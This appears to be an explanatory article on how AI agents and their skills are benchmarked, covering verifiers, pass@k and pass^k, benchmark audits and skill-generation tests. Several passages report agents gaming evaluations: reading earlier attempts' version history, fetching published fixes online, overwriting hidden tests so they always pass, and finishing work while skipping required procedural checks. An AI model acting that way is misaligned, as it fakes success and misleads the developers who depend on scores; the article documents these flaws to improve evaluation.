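# Deterministic verifiers and interactive deployment: what agent benchmarks miss about users, external services and skill revision

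## Agents, skills and how they are tested

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading the results. It might search a code repository, edit a file and run the tests, or look up a customer's order and refund it. Developers measure agents with benchmarks, which are collections of tasks with a rule for scoring each one. Many benchmarks give every agent the same request and starting data, and a program then marks the result as pass or fail. In 2026 researchers applied this method to skills, which are stored packages of instructions that tell an agent how to do a kind of task.

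These scores are easy to compare because little varies between tests. Deployed agents face much more variation because users leave out information, payment systems fail, and companies change their rules after someone has written them down.

### The model and its harness

A language model by itself only produces text. The harness, which some papers call a "scaffold", is the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its actions and manages its context, meaning the text it can read at each step. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites Anthropic's documentation, which describes the company's coding agent, Claude Code, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

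*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) describes how the model and harness work in a loop. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, the tool descriptions and the history so far. The model replies with a final answer or a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. For example, one tool in the customer-service benchmark *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) takes an order number, a list of items and a payment method, and registers a return. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the history, whether a confirmation or an error such as "payment not found", before the model takes its next turn. *MedicalHarness* (2026) reduces the harness to three procedures (build the context, carry out the action, decide when to stop) and defines the agent as the pair of model and harness.

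Under that definition, a benchmark score measures the model and harness together, so a table of scores is not a ranking of models alone. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks drawn from real bug reports in open-source software. No harness led consistently. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 percentage points, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it led one of them by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks.

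Each attempt produces a trajectory, the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and results. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) describe it as a sequence that starts with the opening context and then alternates between model outputs and environment responses. The outcome is the state of the world after the attempt. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent ends by telling the user that the flight is booked. That message is part of the trajectory, and an agent can send it without having made a reservation. The outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

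### What a skill contains

A model's training may cover refunds in general but not a particular shop's procedure for handling them. A skill supplies that procedure. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* compares writing a skill to putting together an onboarding guide for a new employee. Anthropic published its skill format as an open standard in December 2025, and within days OpenAI added skills to the documentation of its coding agent, Codex (Willison, 2025).

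Physically a skill is a folder. Take an invented online shop that wants an agent to handle refunds. Its skill might look like this:

```
refund-handling/
├── SKILL.md
├── scripts/refund_amount.py
├── references/refund-policy.md
└── assets/confirmation-email.txt
```

The file SKILL.md is the only one that the format requires. It opens with a name and a description, and the instructions follow in ordinary language:

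```
---
name: refund-handling
description: Checks refund requests against the shop's
  policy and pays refunds. Use when a customer asks for
  money back on an order.
---
1. Find the order and check that it belongs to the customer.
2. Read references/refund-policy.md. Does the order qualify?
3. Run scripts/refund_amount.py to work out the sum.
4. Pay the refund once, to the original card.
5. Send the text in assets/confirmation-email.txt.
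```

An agent reads a skill in stages. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, it loads the names and descriptions of all installed skills into its context at startup, using about 100 tokens (word fragments) for each skill. When a request seems to match a description, the agent reads the whole of that SKILL.md, which should stay under 5,000 tokens. It opens the other files only if the task calls for them. The agent therefore relies on the description to decide whether to open a skill, and a vague one such as "Helps with PDFs", the specification's own example of a poor description, gives it little information. Scripts help keep results consistent. A program that computes the refund gives the same sum every time, but a model doing the arithmetic in prose may not.

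Skills overlap with other things that developers give agents, and Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish them in *SoK*. A tool performs a single operation through a fixed interface, a plan serves only one task, and a memory stores something that happened. A skill contains a procedure the agent can reuse. At the shop, the function that pays money to a card is a tool, the record of last week's complaint is a memory, and the steps for deciding who gets a refund are the skill. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) add in *SkillsBench* that a skill must apply to a class of problems rather than a single instance, though they acknowledge that the boundary is not absolute.

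Results published by Li and colleagues in February 2026 also give a reason to test skills before trusting them. Skills that people had selected and checked raised the average pass rate by 16.2 percentage points across seven pairings of model and harness, but agents did worse with the skill than without it on 16 of the 84 tasks.

### The parts of a benchmark task

A benchmark task has a request, an environment where the agent can act, an attempt, and a verdict on what the attempt produced.

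The customer's request is complete. She gives her name and asks for a refund, to the card she paid with, for the kettle in order 1182, which cost 40 dollars and arrived twelve days ago. The policy allows refunds within 30 days. The environment is a fixed copy of the shop's database, with tools for reading orders and paying refunds. In the attempt, the agent loads the skill, works through its steps and stops. A program then opens the database and returns a pass if it finds exactly one refund of 40 dollars for order 1182, on the right card, and no changes to any other order.

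The online-shop half of τ-bench is the closest real counterpart, with 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks. Yao and colleagues compare the database at the end of each conversation with the one correct final state, and also check that the agent gave the user any figures that the task called for. For this to work each task must have only one acceptable ending, and that took labour. They ran every shop task more than 40 times with one model and inspected all those with low success rates, looking for ambiguity in the instructions. (A language model plays the customer in τ-bench, so its requests arrive piecemeal, unlike the one above.)

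A program, a language model or a person can grade an agent's work. Anthropic's guide outlines a refund test in which code checks that the refund went through and a second language model judges whether the agent showed empathy. Programs are faster and cheaper than models or people, and a deterministic verifier always gives the same verdict on the same result, though that verdict can be wrong.

The test environment needs as much care as the grading. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. When Liu and Han gave agents web access in early runs, the agents fetched the published fix from the code-hosting site GitHub in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut network access. Computing resources also affect scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line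 tasks, Anthropic measured a gap of 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least resources. Sealing the environment fixes these problems, but an agent that cannot go online to look up the answer also cannot call a live payment service.

### Why developers want cheap, repeatable scores

Teams run benchmarks repeatedly to learn within hours whether a change to a prompt, harness or skill helped. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *EarlyEval* that one development cycle may take dozens of runs. At the June 2026 prices they collected, one pass over SWE-bench Verified cost $715 to $935 across three models, so thirty passes with the cheapest would cost more than $21,000. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of one academic leaderboard, covering nine models and nine benchmarks, at about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts. Running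 every test eight times would cost roughly $320,000.

*Evaluating More with Less* (2026) reports cutting the cost of one evaluation from 225 dollars to 47 by running a well-chosen fifth of the tasks. Shi and colleagues stop an attempt once its outcome looks predictable, which saved about a quarter of the steps on SWE-bench Verified and shifted each agent's score by 1.1 points on average. Few developers put a live customer into every test, because people cost money, take time and never have the same conversation twice. Anthropic recommends running automated tests on every change to an agent because they are fast and reproducible, but warns that they can create false confidence if they do not match real usage.

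A deterministic verifier always gives the same verdict on the same result, but an agent may produce a different result each time it runs. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agent configurations ten times on SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst scores from ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Scores varied even at temperature zero, which in theory removes chance from a model's choice of words. Trajectories usually diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these small differences grew into different strategies. An improvement of two or three points between two single runs may therefore be due to chance.

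### Success once, and success every time

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes between success in one attempt, success with retries and success in every attempt. The usual success rate, pass@1, measures success in one attempt. With retries, pass@k measures the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) applied it to programs that unit tests could check. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts succeed, with customer service in mind.

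Suppose the refund agent succeeds at its task 70% of the time, and suppose its attempts are independent, so that a failure makes the next attempt neither more nor less likely to fail. The chance that three attempts all fail is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, and pass@3 is everything else: 97.3%. The chance that all three succeed is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, so pass^3 is 34.3%. With p for the success rate on one attempt, the general formulas are:

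- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

In practice, nobody knows p, so testers estimate both quantities from a batch of recorded attempts. They consider every possible group of k attempts and calculate the share with at least one success for pass@k, and the share with only successes for pass^k. If seven of ten attempts succeeded, there are 120 groups of three. One group contains only failures and 35 contain only successes, which gives estimates of 99.2% for pass@3 and 29.2% for pass^3. These differ from the true values of 97.3% and 34.3% because ten attempts are a small sample, but the estimates average out to the true values over many such batches.

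The formulas hold for a single task but not for a benchmark's average score. An agent that always solves 70% of the tasks and never solves the others has a pass@3 and a pass^3 of 70%. Real agents fall between this case and one where every task is equally hard. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 63.5% for the model Devstral-2 in a minimal harness. If every task had been equally hard, pass@5 would have been 99% and pass^5 about 10%. The measured figures were 76.2% and 49.1%, because the agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

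The choice between pass@k and pass^k depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. A programmer who can run the tests on five drafts and keep the one that works cares about pass@5. A shop that issues refunds can't simply discard the wrong ones, so pass^k is closer to what it needs. *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports pass@3 on SkillGenBench, its benchmark for how well models write skills. Repeated attempts also may not be independent. While a payment service is down, for example, the third attempt fails for the same reason as the first.

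### The same refund in use

Once the shop deploys its agent, a customer writes that her kettle is no good and she wants her money back. She gives no order number, and she has bought two kettles this year. The agent finds the right order and sees that the kettle arrived 34 days ago, four days past the limit. She explains that she was travelling and asks the shop to make an exception. Before the agent has settled that, she asks for a replacement instead, then changes her mind and asks for the refund again.

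Suppose the shop agrees. The agent calls the payment service, and the call times out without returning a confirmation or an error. The 40 dollars may already have left the shop's account, so a second call could pay her twice. The next month, the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14. The skill's policy file still lists 30 days, and until somebody revises it, the agent will keep approving refunds that the shop no longer offers.

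Unlike deployment, the test gives the agent a complete request, a copy of the database and a policy that does not change. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their own benchmark also under-represents agents that negotiate with users, call external services interactively or revise skills after deployment. A shop owner with a pass rate from the test still has to ask how well it predicts the agent's performance with real customers.

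## Deterministic verifiers: what they check, where they err and which tasks they exclude

A pass rate can mislead the shop owner even when the test customers resemble the real ones, because the program that grades the attempts may be wrong. Its errors are hard to notice because rerunning the program on the same result repeats them.

### Determinism and validity

A deterministic verifier gives the same verdict whenever it receives the same result, which may be a database, a file, a code change or the whole trajectory. Developers can check determinism by running the verifier twice on the same input.

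Validity is separate from determinism. A verifier is valid for a task if it passes acceptable work and fails unacceptable work. A verifier that passed every refund, for example, would be deterministic but wrong about every refund the agent mishandled. Rerunning a verifier cannot show whether it is valid. Someone, usually an expert who reads the attempt, has to judge the work independently and compare that judgment with the verifier's result.

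Some verifiers are also not fully deterministic. Tests run the code they check, and the result can depend on the operating system or the version of Python. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) lists spurious failures caused by such differences among the faults of the original SWE-bench, the larger collection from which SWE-bench Verified comes. Benchmark developers therefore try to keep the environment constant as well as the tests.

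### What a verifier inspects

The shop could use any of these checks on its refund agent:

| What the program inspects | Example of a check | How the verdict could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Code, through hidden tests | The agent repairs `refund_amount.py`. The tests run the script on sample orders and compare the sums. | No sample order includes a discount, so a script that ignores discounts passes. |
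| The final state of a database | The database must hold one new refund of 40 dollars for order 1182 and no other change. | The agent adds a harmless note to the order and fails. |
| An output file | The agent writes a spreadsheet of the month's refunds. The total must be correct to the cent. | The total is correct, but the agent gave the column another name. |
| Effects in the trajectory | The log must show one payment and no change to the customer's address. | The agent corrects an address at the customer's request and fails. |

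SWE-bench checks an agent's fix with tests the agent can't see. Each task has some tests that fail on the old code and pass once the bug is correctly fixed. It also has regression tests, which pass both before and after a correct fix and so catch damage to other parts of the code. The agent is given the bug report and the code, and its fix must pass all the tests.

Comparisons of a final state vary in strictness. τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench, compares hashes, which are short fingerprints of the whole database, so any difference produces a fail. A looser verifier could check only the refund record, but it would miss an unwanted change to another order. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends that test authors allow for every acceptable final state and also check the parts of the environment that the agent should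 have left alone. This is manageable for a 40-dollar refund but much harder for a request such as "find me a better kettle for under 50 dollars", which has many good answers.

Checks on the trajectory can catch actions that don't change the final state, such as an agent reading another customer's records. They can also penalise a sensible route that the test author did not foresee. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) calls this "trajectory lock-in".

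### Model judges and human judges

None of the programs in the table could check whether the agent's email to the customer was clear. To assess clarity, a developer can give a judge, either a language model or a person, a rubric listing criteria to mark as met or unmet. The judge can recognise a good answer even when the test author did not anticipate its wording.

But the judge adds its own variation. In LiveMCPBench, a benchmark of tool use, a model writes new criteria for each task on every run, and a model then applies them. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same 95-task setup 23 times and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. The agent also made new attempts in every run, so the judge accounts for only part of that spread.

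Fixing the rubric in advance helps. In *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two experts settled the criteria for each task beforehand, and the judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with a human on about 96% of 941 decisions. But the choice of judge still mattered. On a sample of 50 tasks, GPT-5.5 found that Claude Opus 4.8 had met every criterion for the finished work on 52%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 found that it had done so on 30%. A task counts only if every criterion is met, so a stricter reading of one criterion can turn a pass into a fail. Both judges ranked the three models they compared in the same order, which suggests that such scores are better for choosing between agents than for estimating how often one succeeds.

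### The case for programs

A deterministic verifier marks the same output the same way every time, so a developer comparing two versions of a skill can rule out a more lenient judge as the reason for a difference in scores. The difference could still come from variation in the agent's behavior between runs.

Programs also save a lot of labour. The expert review by Vaghasiya and colleagues took 89 hours for 496 attempts, or about 11 minutes each. Reviewing one pass over the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified would take about 90 hours at that pace, and development teams may make dozens of passes.

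Model judges can be biased as well as inconsistent. Evaluating Evals' *SkillsBench Review* warns that they may favour certain styles of output or give higher scores to models from their own family. Li, Zhou and colleagues produced their tasks with GPT-5.5 and, because of a related concern, left all GPT models out of their comparison. A program that checks for a refund record does not have these biases. Its mistakes are also easier to repair, because anyone can read a faulty test, correct it and mark the stored results again.

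Developers can also use the verdicts for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that earned a reward more likely. This takes a very large number of verdicts, which programs can easily supply. A lax test is more harmful when used for training, because training will reinforce any trick that earns a pass.

Jiang and colleagues argue that a skill offers reliability as well as convenience, because a procedure that has worked in several contexts is more dependable than a plan the agent makes on the spot, just as a tested library function is more dependable than newly written code. Their main evidence on evaluation is SkillsBench, which uses programmatic tests. The comparison with library functions is limited because tests of those functions mostly check what they return, while a skill also governs what the agent does along the way. Jiang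 and colleagues list safety beside correct outcomes as something to verify.

### False passes and false fails

A false pass is a verdict that accepts unacceptable work, and a false fail is a verdict that rejects acceptable work. Let p be the share of attempts with acceptable work, a the share of acceptable work that fails, and b the share of unacceptable work that passes. Then:

- reported score = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

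Suppose an agent does acceptable work on 60% of its attempts, and the verifier rejects 10% of acceptable work (a) and passes 15% of unacceptable work (b). The reported score is 60%, with 54 points from acceptable work and 6 from unacceptable work. The score is correct even though 12% of the verdicts are wrong, because the two kinds of error cancel out. They don't cancel for an agent that does acceptable work 90% of the time, which would score 82.5%. The true gap of 30 points between the two agents would therefore shrink to 22.5. A perfect agent would score 90%.

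Vaghasiya and colleagues found both false failures and false passes in τ²-Bench. In one task, the user cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights would cost. The agent made all the right changes to the database and correctly answered $708, but it failed because the verifier searched its reply for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In another task, the user wanted to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a human without starting either return. The agent passed because the verifier checked for an unchanged database.

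In a study by Vaghasiya and colleagues, experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of 496 attempts (18.5%) across four benchmarks. The rate was 16% for the two benchmarks that mainly use programs to judge attempts (51 of 312) and 22% for the two that use model judges (41 of 184). This does not show that programs are more accurate, because the tasks differed and each benchmark had only one agent. The researchers also present their own benchmark as an improvement, so they have some incentive to find faults in the others.

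### An audit of ten benchmarks

A benchmark can have flaws in its tasks and reporting as well as in its marking. Zhu and colleagues distinguish outcome validity, which holds when a positive verdict means the agent succeeded at the task, from task validity, which holds when an agent can succeed only if it has the ability being tested. They turned these conditions into a checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks in 2025. Seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven in task validity. All ten fell short on reporting, and eight had design weaknesses that their developers did not acknowledge.

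Some of the flaws were severe. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming, kept its tests in a password-protected archive that agents could overwrite without the password. An agent could replace the tests with one that always passed and score 100% without doing the work. On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that did nothing scored 38%, because that share of the requests was impossible and the verifier checked only that the database had not changed for them. KernelBench tests code for graphics processors on random numbers, but it never varied the data's shape or memory layout. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this gap raised the rate of apparently correct code by 31 percentage points.

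Verifier errors also lowered scores. OSWorld has agents operate a computer, and some of its checks looked for particular elements on live web pages. By the time of the audit, changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks, which lowered one agent's Chrome score by 28 points.

The checklist also helped to repair CVE-Bench, which asks agents to attack vulnerable websites. In one type of attack, the attacker gets the answer to a yes-or-no question by adding a command that makes the database pause if the answer is yes, then timing the reply. The verifier looked for the command SLEEP in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting it anywhere in a query, even if the database never paused. This flaw had inflated performance by 32.5%.

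Researchers still use the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), for example, goes through it part by part and names the lack of a human baseline as its main gap. Among other things, the checklist tells developers to keep agents away from the answers, clear leftover data between tasks and write an automatic solver to prove each task is possible. It also tells them to freeze the environment on release and advises against using external websites that keep changing. The OSWorld case shows why, but a developer who follows this advice cannot test how an agent copes when a live service changes.

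### The end of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to try to fix bad tests in SWE-bench. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three reviewing each one, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same.

The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the slowdown. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

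Most of these flaws produce false fails. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One task was to make a diagram tool in the Python project pylint read type hints. The hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name crashes the tests. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

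The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 hard tasks, so it represents about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If those tasks were impossible, an agent that had never seen the answers could score at most about 84%, and the best score was already close to that. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated the share of flawed tasks at 5% to 10%.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that the problems or their solutions had appeared in the models' training data. The tasks come from public code, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Contamination can also help a model pass bad tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not call for. The model's reasoning shows that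 it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software, so passing such a task is better evidence of memory than of programming skill.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a set of longer tasks on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew that recommendation after auditing the new benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 of them, and a separate review by five software engineers per task confirmed 249.

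If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes every sound task scores only 70%, so the best model's 80.3% means it passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lax tests explain some of these passes. The engineers judged that the tests for 9.4% of the benchmark checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Copying may explain more of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models took solutions from the projects' version histories. An independent audit of the full set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. OpenAI's estimate is higher, but it also includes tasks with lax tests.

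### Passing the tests and getting the code accepted

Even a sound set of tests covers only part of what a software project wants from a contribution. The maintainers, who decide what goes into the project, also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measures the difference. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it means accepting it into the project.)

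METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes by AI agents, most of which had passed the tests, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of those. METR treated that rate as the maximum and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

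After the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test score. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap between the acceptance rate and the test score was 35 points.

Some of the rejected changes did not fix the bug, and others fixed it but broke something else. Both kinds are false passes by any standard. Other changes worked but were badly written, and whether they count as false passes depends on what the score is meant to measure. They resolve the bug but don't save the maintainer much time if somebody has to rewrite them.

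METR found few false fails. Maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests on 27 tasks and found an acceptable change for only one task. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and METR's tasks came from only three projects. A change that fails a flawed test can also still be wrong.

METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

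Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, has built a benchmark that assesses whether a maintainer would merge the change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading uses hidden tests and a rubric that maintainers write for each task, which covers correct behaviour, damage to existing functions, clean style and the project's conventions. Cognition launched version 2.0 in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%, in the comparison Anthropic published the next month in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That is well below the 80.9% that models had reached on SWE-bench Verified, but the tasks also differ, so stricter grading may explain only part of the drop.

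### A correct result by the wrong procedure

The shop's refund skill starts with a check that the order belongs to the customer. An agent could skip this check, refund 40 dollars to the right card and still leave the database in the state the verifier requires. Skipping the check causes harm only when someone requests a refund on another person's order.

SkillForgeBench measures how often agents finish the work without following the procedure. Each of its 842 tasks comes from a different skill and has two sets of criteria, one for the finished files and one for the trajectory. In one task, the agent analyses how much of the world's nickel supply a single country controls. Ten criteria concern the files and seven concern how the agent worked, including whether it calculated the shares from the supplied workbook and checked them before reporting them. An agent that remembered the correct share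 from training could write an accurate report and still break that rule.

Li, Zhou and colleagues tested eight models in the same harness, with the skill available. Claude Opus 4.8 met every criterion for the finished work on 40.9% of tasks, but every criterion for the procedure on only 27.7%. It therefore completed the work but breached the procedure on at least 13.2% of tasks. A check on the final files alone would have missed a breach in at least 32% of the tasks it completed. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 12.6% and 2.4%, the same calculation gives at least 80%.

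Some breaches matter more than others, and a rubric for procedure can penalise a good alternative route, as a trajectory check can. Two experts reviewed a sample of the procedural criteria, partly to check for this problem, and rated them about 4.5 out of 5 on average. The procedural scores also come from a model judge, so they are sensitive to the choice of judge, as described above.

A program could catch some of these breaches. For example, a verifier can search the refund agent's log to check whether it looked up the order's owner before paying. It is much harder to write a program that checks whether the agent weighed its sources sensibly in the nickel task.

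### Work that no program can grade

A rule that every task must have a programmatic check affects which tasks get into a benchmark in the first place. The argument that this leaves out important work runs as follows:

1. A benchmark that uses only deterministic verifiers admits a task only if a program can check the result.
2. For some professional work, no program can check whether the result is good.
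3. Such a benchmark therefore contains none of that work, and its scores are not direct evidence about it.

The first premise is true of SkillsBench by design, since it requires automated tests and avoids model judges to make its results reproducible. For the second, Evaluating Evals gives the example of a lawyer who proposes a task on whether a non-compete clause, which stops an employee from joining a competitor, is enforceable. The benchmark would have to reject the task, however realistic, because no automated test can grade the answer. The review also mentions a manager who weighs a supplier's proposal against competing priorities. It counts 17 software engineering tasks in SkillsBench, three in manufacturing, two in healthcare and none in law, although the contributor guide names law as a priority.

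That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the review offers another explanation for it. Contributors earned co-authorship of the paper, which means more to a graduate student than to a practising lawyer. The non-compete task is also hypothetical. We can't tell from the absence of legal tasks how many the testing rule excluded and how many nobody wrote.

The second premise also applies to fewer tasks than the review suggests. Another of the review's examples is deciding whether a patient meets the entry criteria for a clinical trial. A panel of doctors could agree on the answer for each patient in advance, and a program could compare the agent's yes or no with theirs. The test is feasible, though it would need many patients because an agent could guess right half the time. Testing whether an agent can judge if a non-compete clause is enforceable is harder, because competent lawyers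 may disagree, which would leave no agreed answer for the program to use.

The rule may therefore admit only the parts of a profession that can be checked automatically. A program can check whether an agent found the notice period in a contract, but not whether its advice on signing the contract was wise. An agent could do well on "legal" tasks of the first kind without anyone having tested its advice. The review suggests that skills might help most with work that depends on judgement. SkillsBench has no such tasks, so its results cannot test this suggestion.

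One reply is that the argument applies only to benchmarks that use only programs for grading. HealthBench and TutorBench, two examples in the review, use model judges with detailed rubrics. For GDPval, another benchmark of professional work, experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole. The review also proposes that experts compare two pieces of work without knowing which agent had a skill.

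*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) comes closest to ordinary commercial work. It gives agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often reviewers judge the result at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at launch. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The index showed this rapid progress without reducing the projects to automated tests.

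A benchmark can also combine a program with a model judge. In Tool-Veritas, built by Vaghasiya and colleagues, a program first checks the facts, such as whether a calendar event exists. A model judge then assesses only qualities that a program cannot check reliably, such as whether the agent confirmed the change adequately, and it cannot overturn a fail from the program. The final verdicts matched those of experts in 401 of 420 cases, and all 19 disagreements were false fails.

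Human judgement has limits as a standard too. METR's maintainers rejected 32% of changes that their projects had already accepted. Human judgement is also slow and expensive, so Evaluating Evals suggests using model judges for routine scoring, with periodic comparisons by human experts to check that the judges' standards have not shifted.

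## Fixed downstream execution: how one part of an agent is measured alone

A verifier can correctly mark an attempt as failed without showing why it failed. Suppose the shop has a model write its refund skill from the company handbook, and an agent that is supposed to use the skill pays a customer twice. The skill may have left out the rule about paying only once. The agent may have read the rule and ignored it, or its harness may have failed to load the skill. The payment tool in the test environment may have malfunctioned. To measure how well the model writes skills, a developer has to separate failures caused by a bad skill from failures with other causes.

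### Where a failure can come from

Agents often don't open a skill. *OpenSkillEval* (Ying, Ai and colleagues, 2026) placed popular skills where agents could find them and checked 100 tasks per agent. On average, the agents opened the skill in about 48% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 in only about 20%. An explicit instruction to use the skill raised the average to 94%, but the agents still skipped some of the skill's steps.

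The harness also affects how much a skill helps. A later version of SkillsBench, available by June 2026, has 87 tasks and 18 model-harness pairings. Li and colleagues used it to test Claude Opus 4.7 with the same curated (human-checked) skills in two harnesses. The skills raised its pass rate by 18 points in Claude Code and by 11 points in OpenHands, an open-source harness.

Sometimes a failure that looks like a clear case of a bad skill is partly due to the test. In one SkillsBench task, an agent had to work out the mass of a 3D-scanned object. A model-written skill gave millimetres as the unit of the scan's coordinates, and the agent ran the skill's conversion script without questioning it. Its answer was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill included a warning against this assumption, but ten days later the developers changed the verifier to accept the millimetre reading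 as well.

### Changing only the generator

Let S(g, e, u, w) be the chance that an attempt at a typical task succeeds, where:

- g is the skill generator, the model and method that write the skill
- e is the executor, the agent (model and harness) that loads the finished skill and attempts the task
- u is the user
- w is the state of the outside world, such as the payment service and the refund policy in force that day

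In fixed downstream execution, a developer chooses one executor e₀, one user u₀ and one state of the world w₀, and changes only the generator. To compare two generators, the developer measures:

- S(g₁, e₀, u₀, w₀) − S(g₂, e₀, u₀, w₀)

Apart from chance and verifier errors, any difference must come from the skills, because nothing else changed. The developer can also run the executor without a skill to see whether either generator helped.

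### How SkillGenBench works

SkillGenBench, which Zhou and colleagues published in May 2026, applies this method to 187 tasks. The generator receives a code repository or a set of long documents and writes a skill without access to the tests or reference answers. An executor then attempts a task with that skill.

In one task, an agent must use the Python library Faker to generate 100 made-up customer profiles with no repeated usernames. The library's ordinary username function may return duplicates. A good skill includes instructions to call `fake.unique.user_name()` instead, and to set the random seed before generating anything so that the output matches the reference exactly.

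The generator may write its skill before or after seeing the task. If it sees the task first, it can pick out the few procedures that matter. Otherwise it has to build a library of skills from the source material alone, and those skills may not cover the tasks that come up. The shop faces this second case because it has to write its refund skill before any customer gets in touch.

Zhou and colleagues built the tasks in five stages:

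1. A model turns the source material into a graph of entities and the relations between them.
2. A model proposes realistic uses for the material, such as a tool that checks compliance with a rulebook.
3. A model writes a task and test cases for each use.
4. A strong model, such as GPT-5, attempts the task without the source material and then with it. The task goes back to stage 3 if the pass rate reaches 20% without the material or 50% with it.
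5. The developers generate a reference skill and refine it using the test results. If the task still fails with that skill, it goes back to stage 3.

Human reviewers then kept 187 of 678 candidate tasks. The filters make the tasks hard on purpose, so a low pass rate doesn't show that agents fail at ordinary work with code and documents. Stage 5 is meant to ensure that each task is solvable with some skill, but the reference skill was developed using test results that the competing generators never get.

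Hidden tests with fixed answers score many of the tasks, but not all. In one task, the agent must redraw a photograph of a mountain in the style of an animated film, which has no single correct result. For such outputs, the benchmark may measure how closely an image or text resembles a reference, or use a model as a judge. The judge's inconsistency therefore adds some variation to the scores, even though the executor and environment stay the same.

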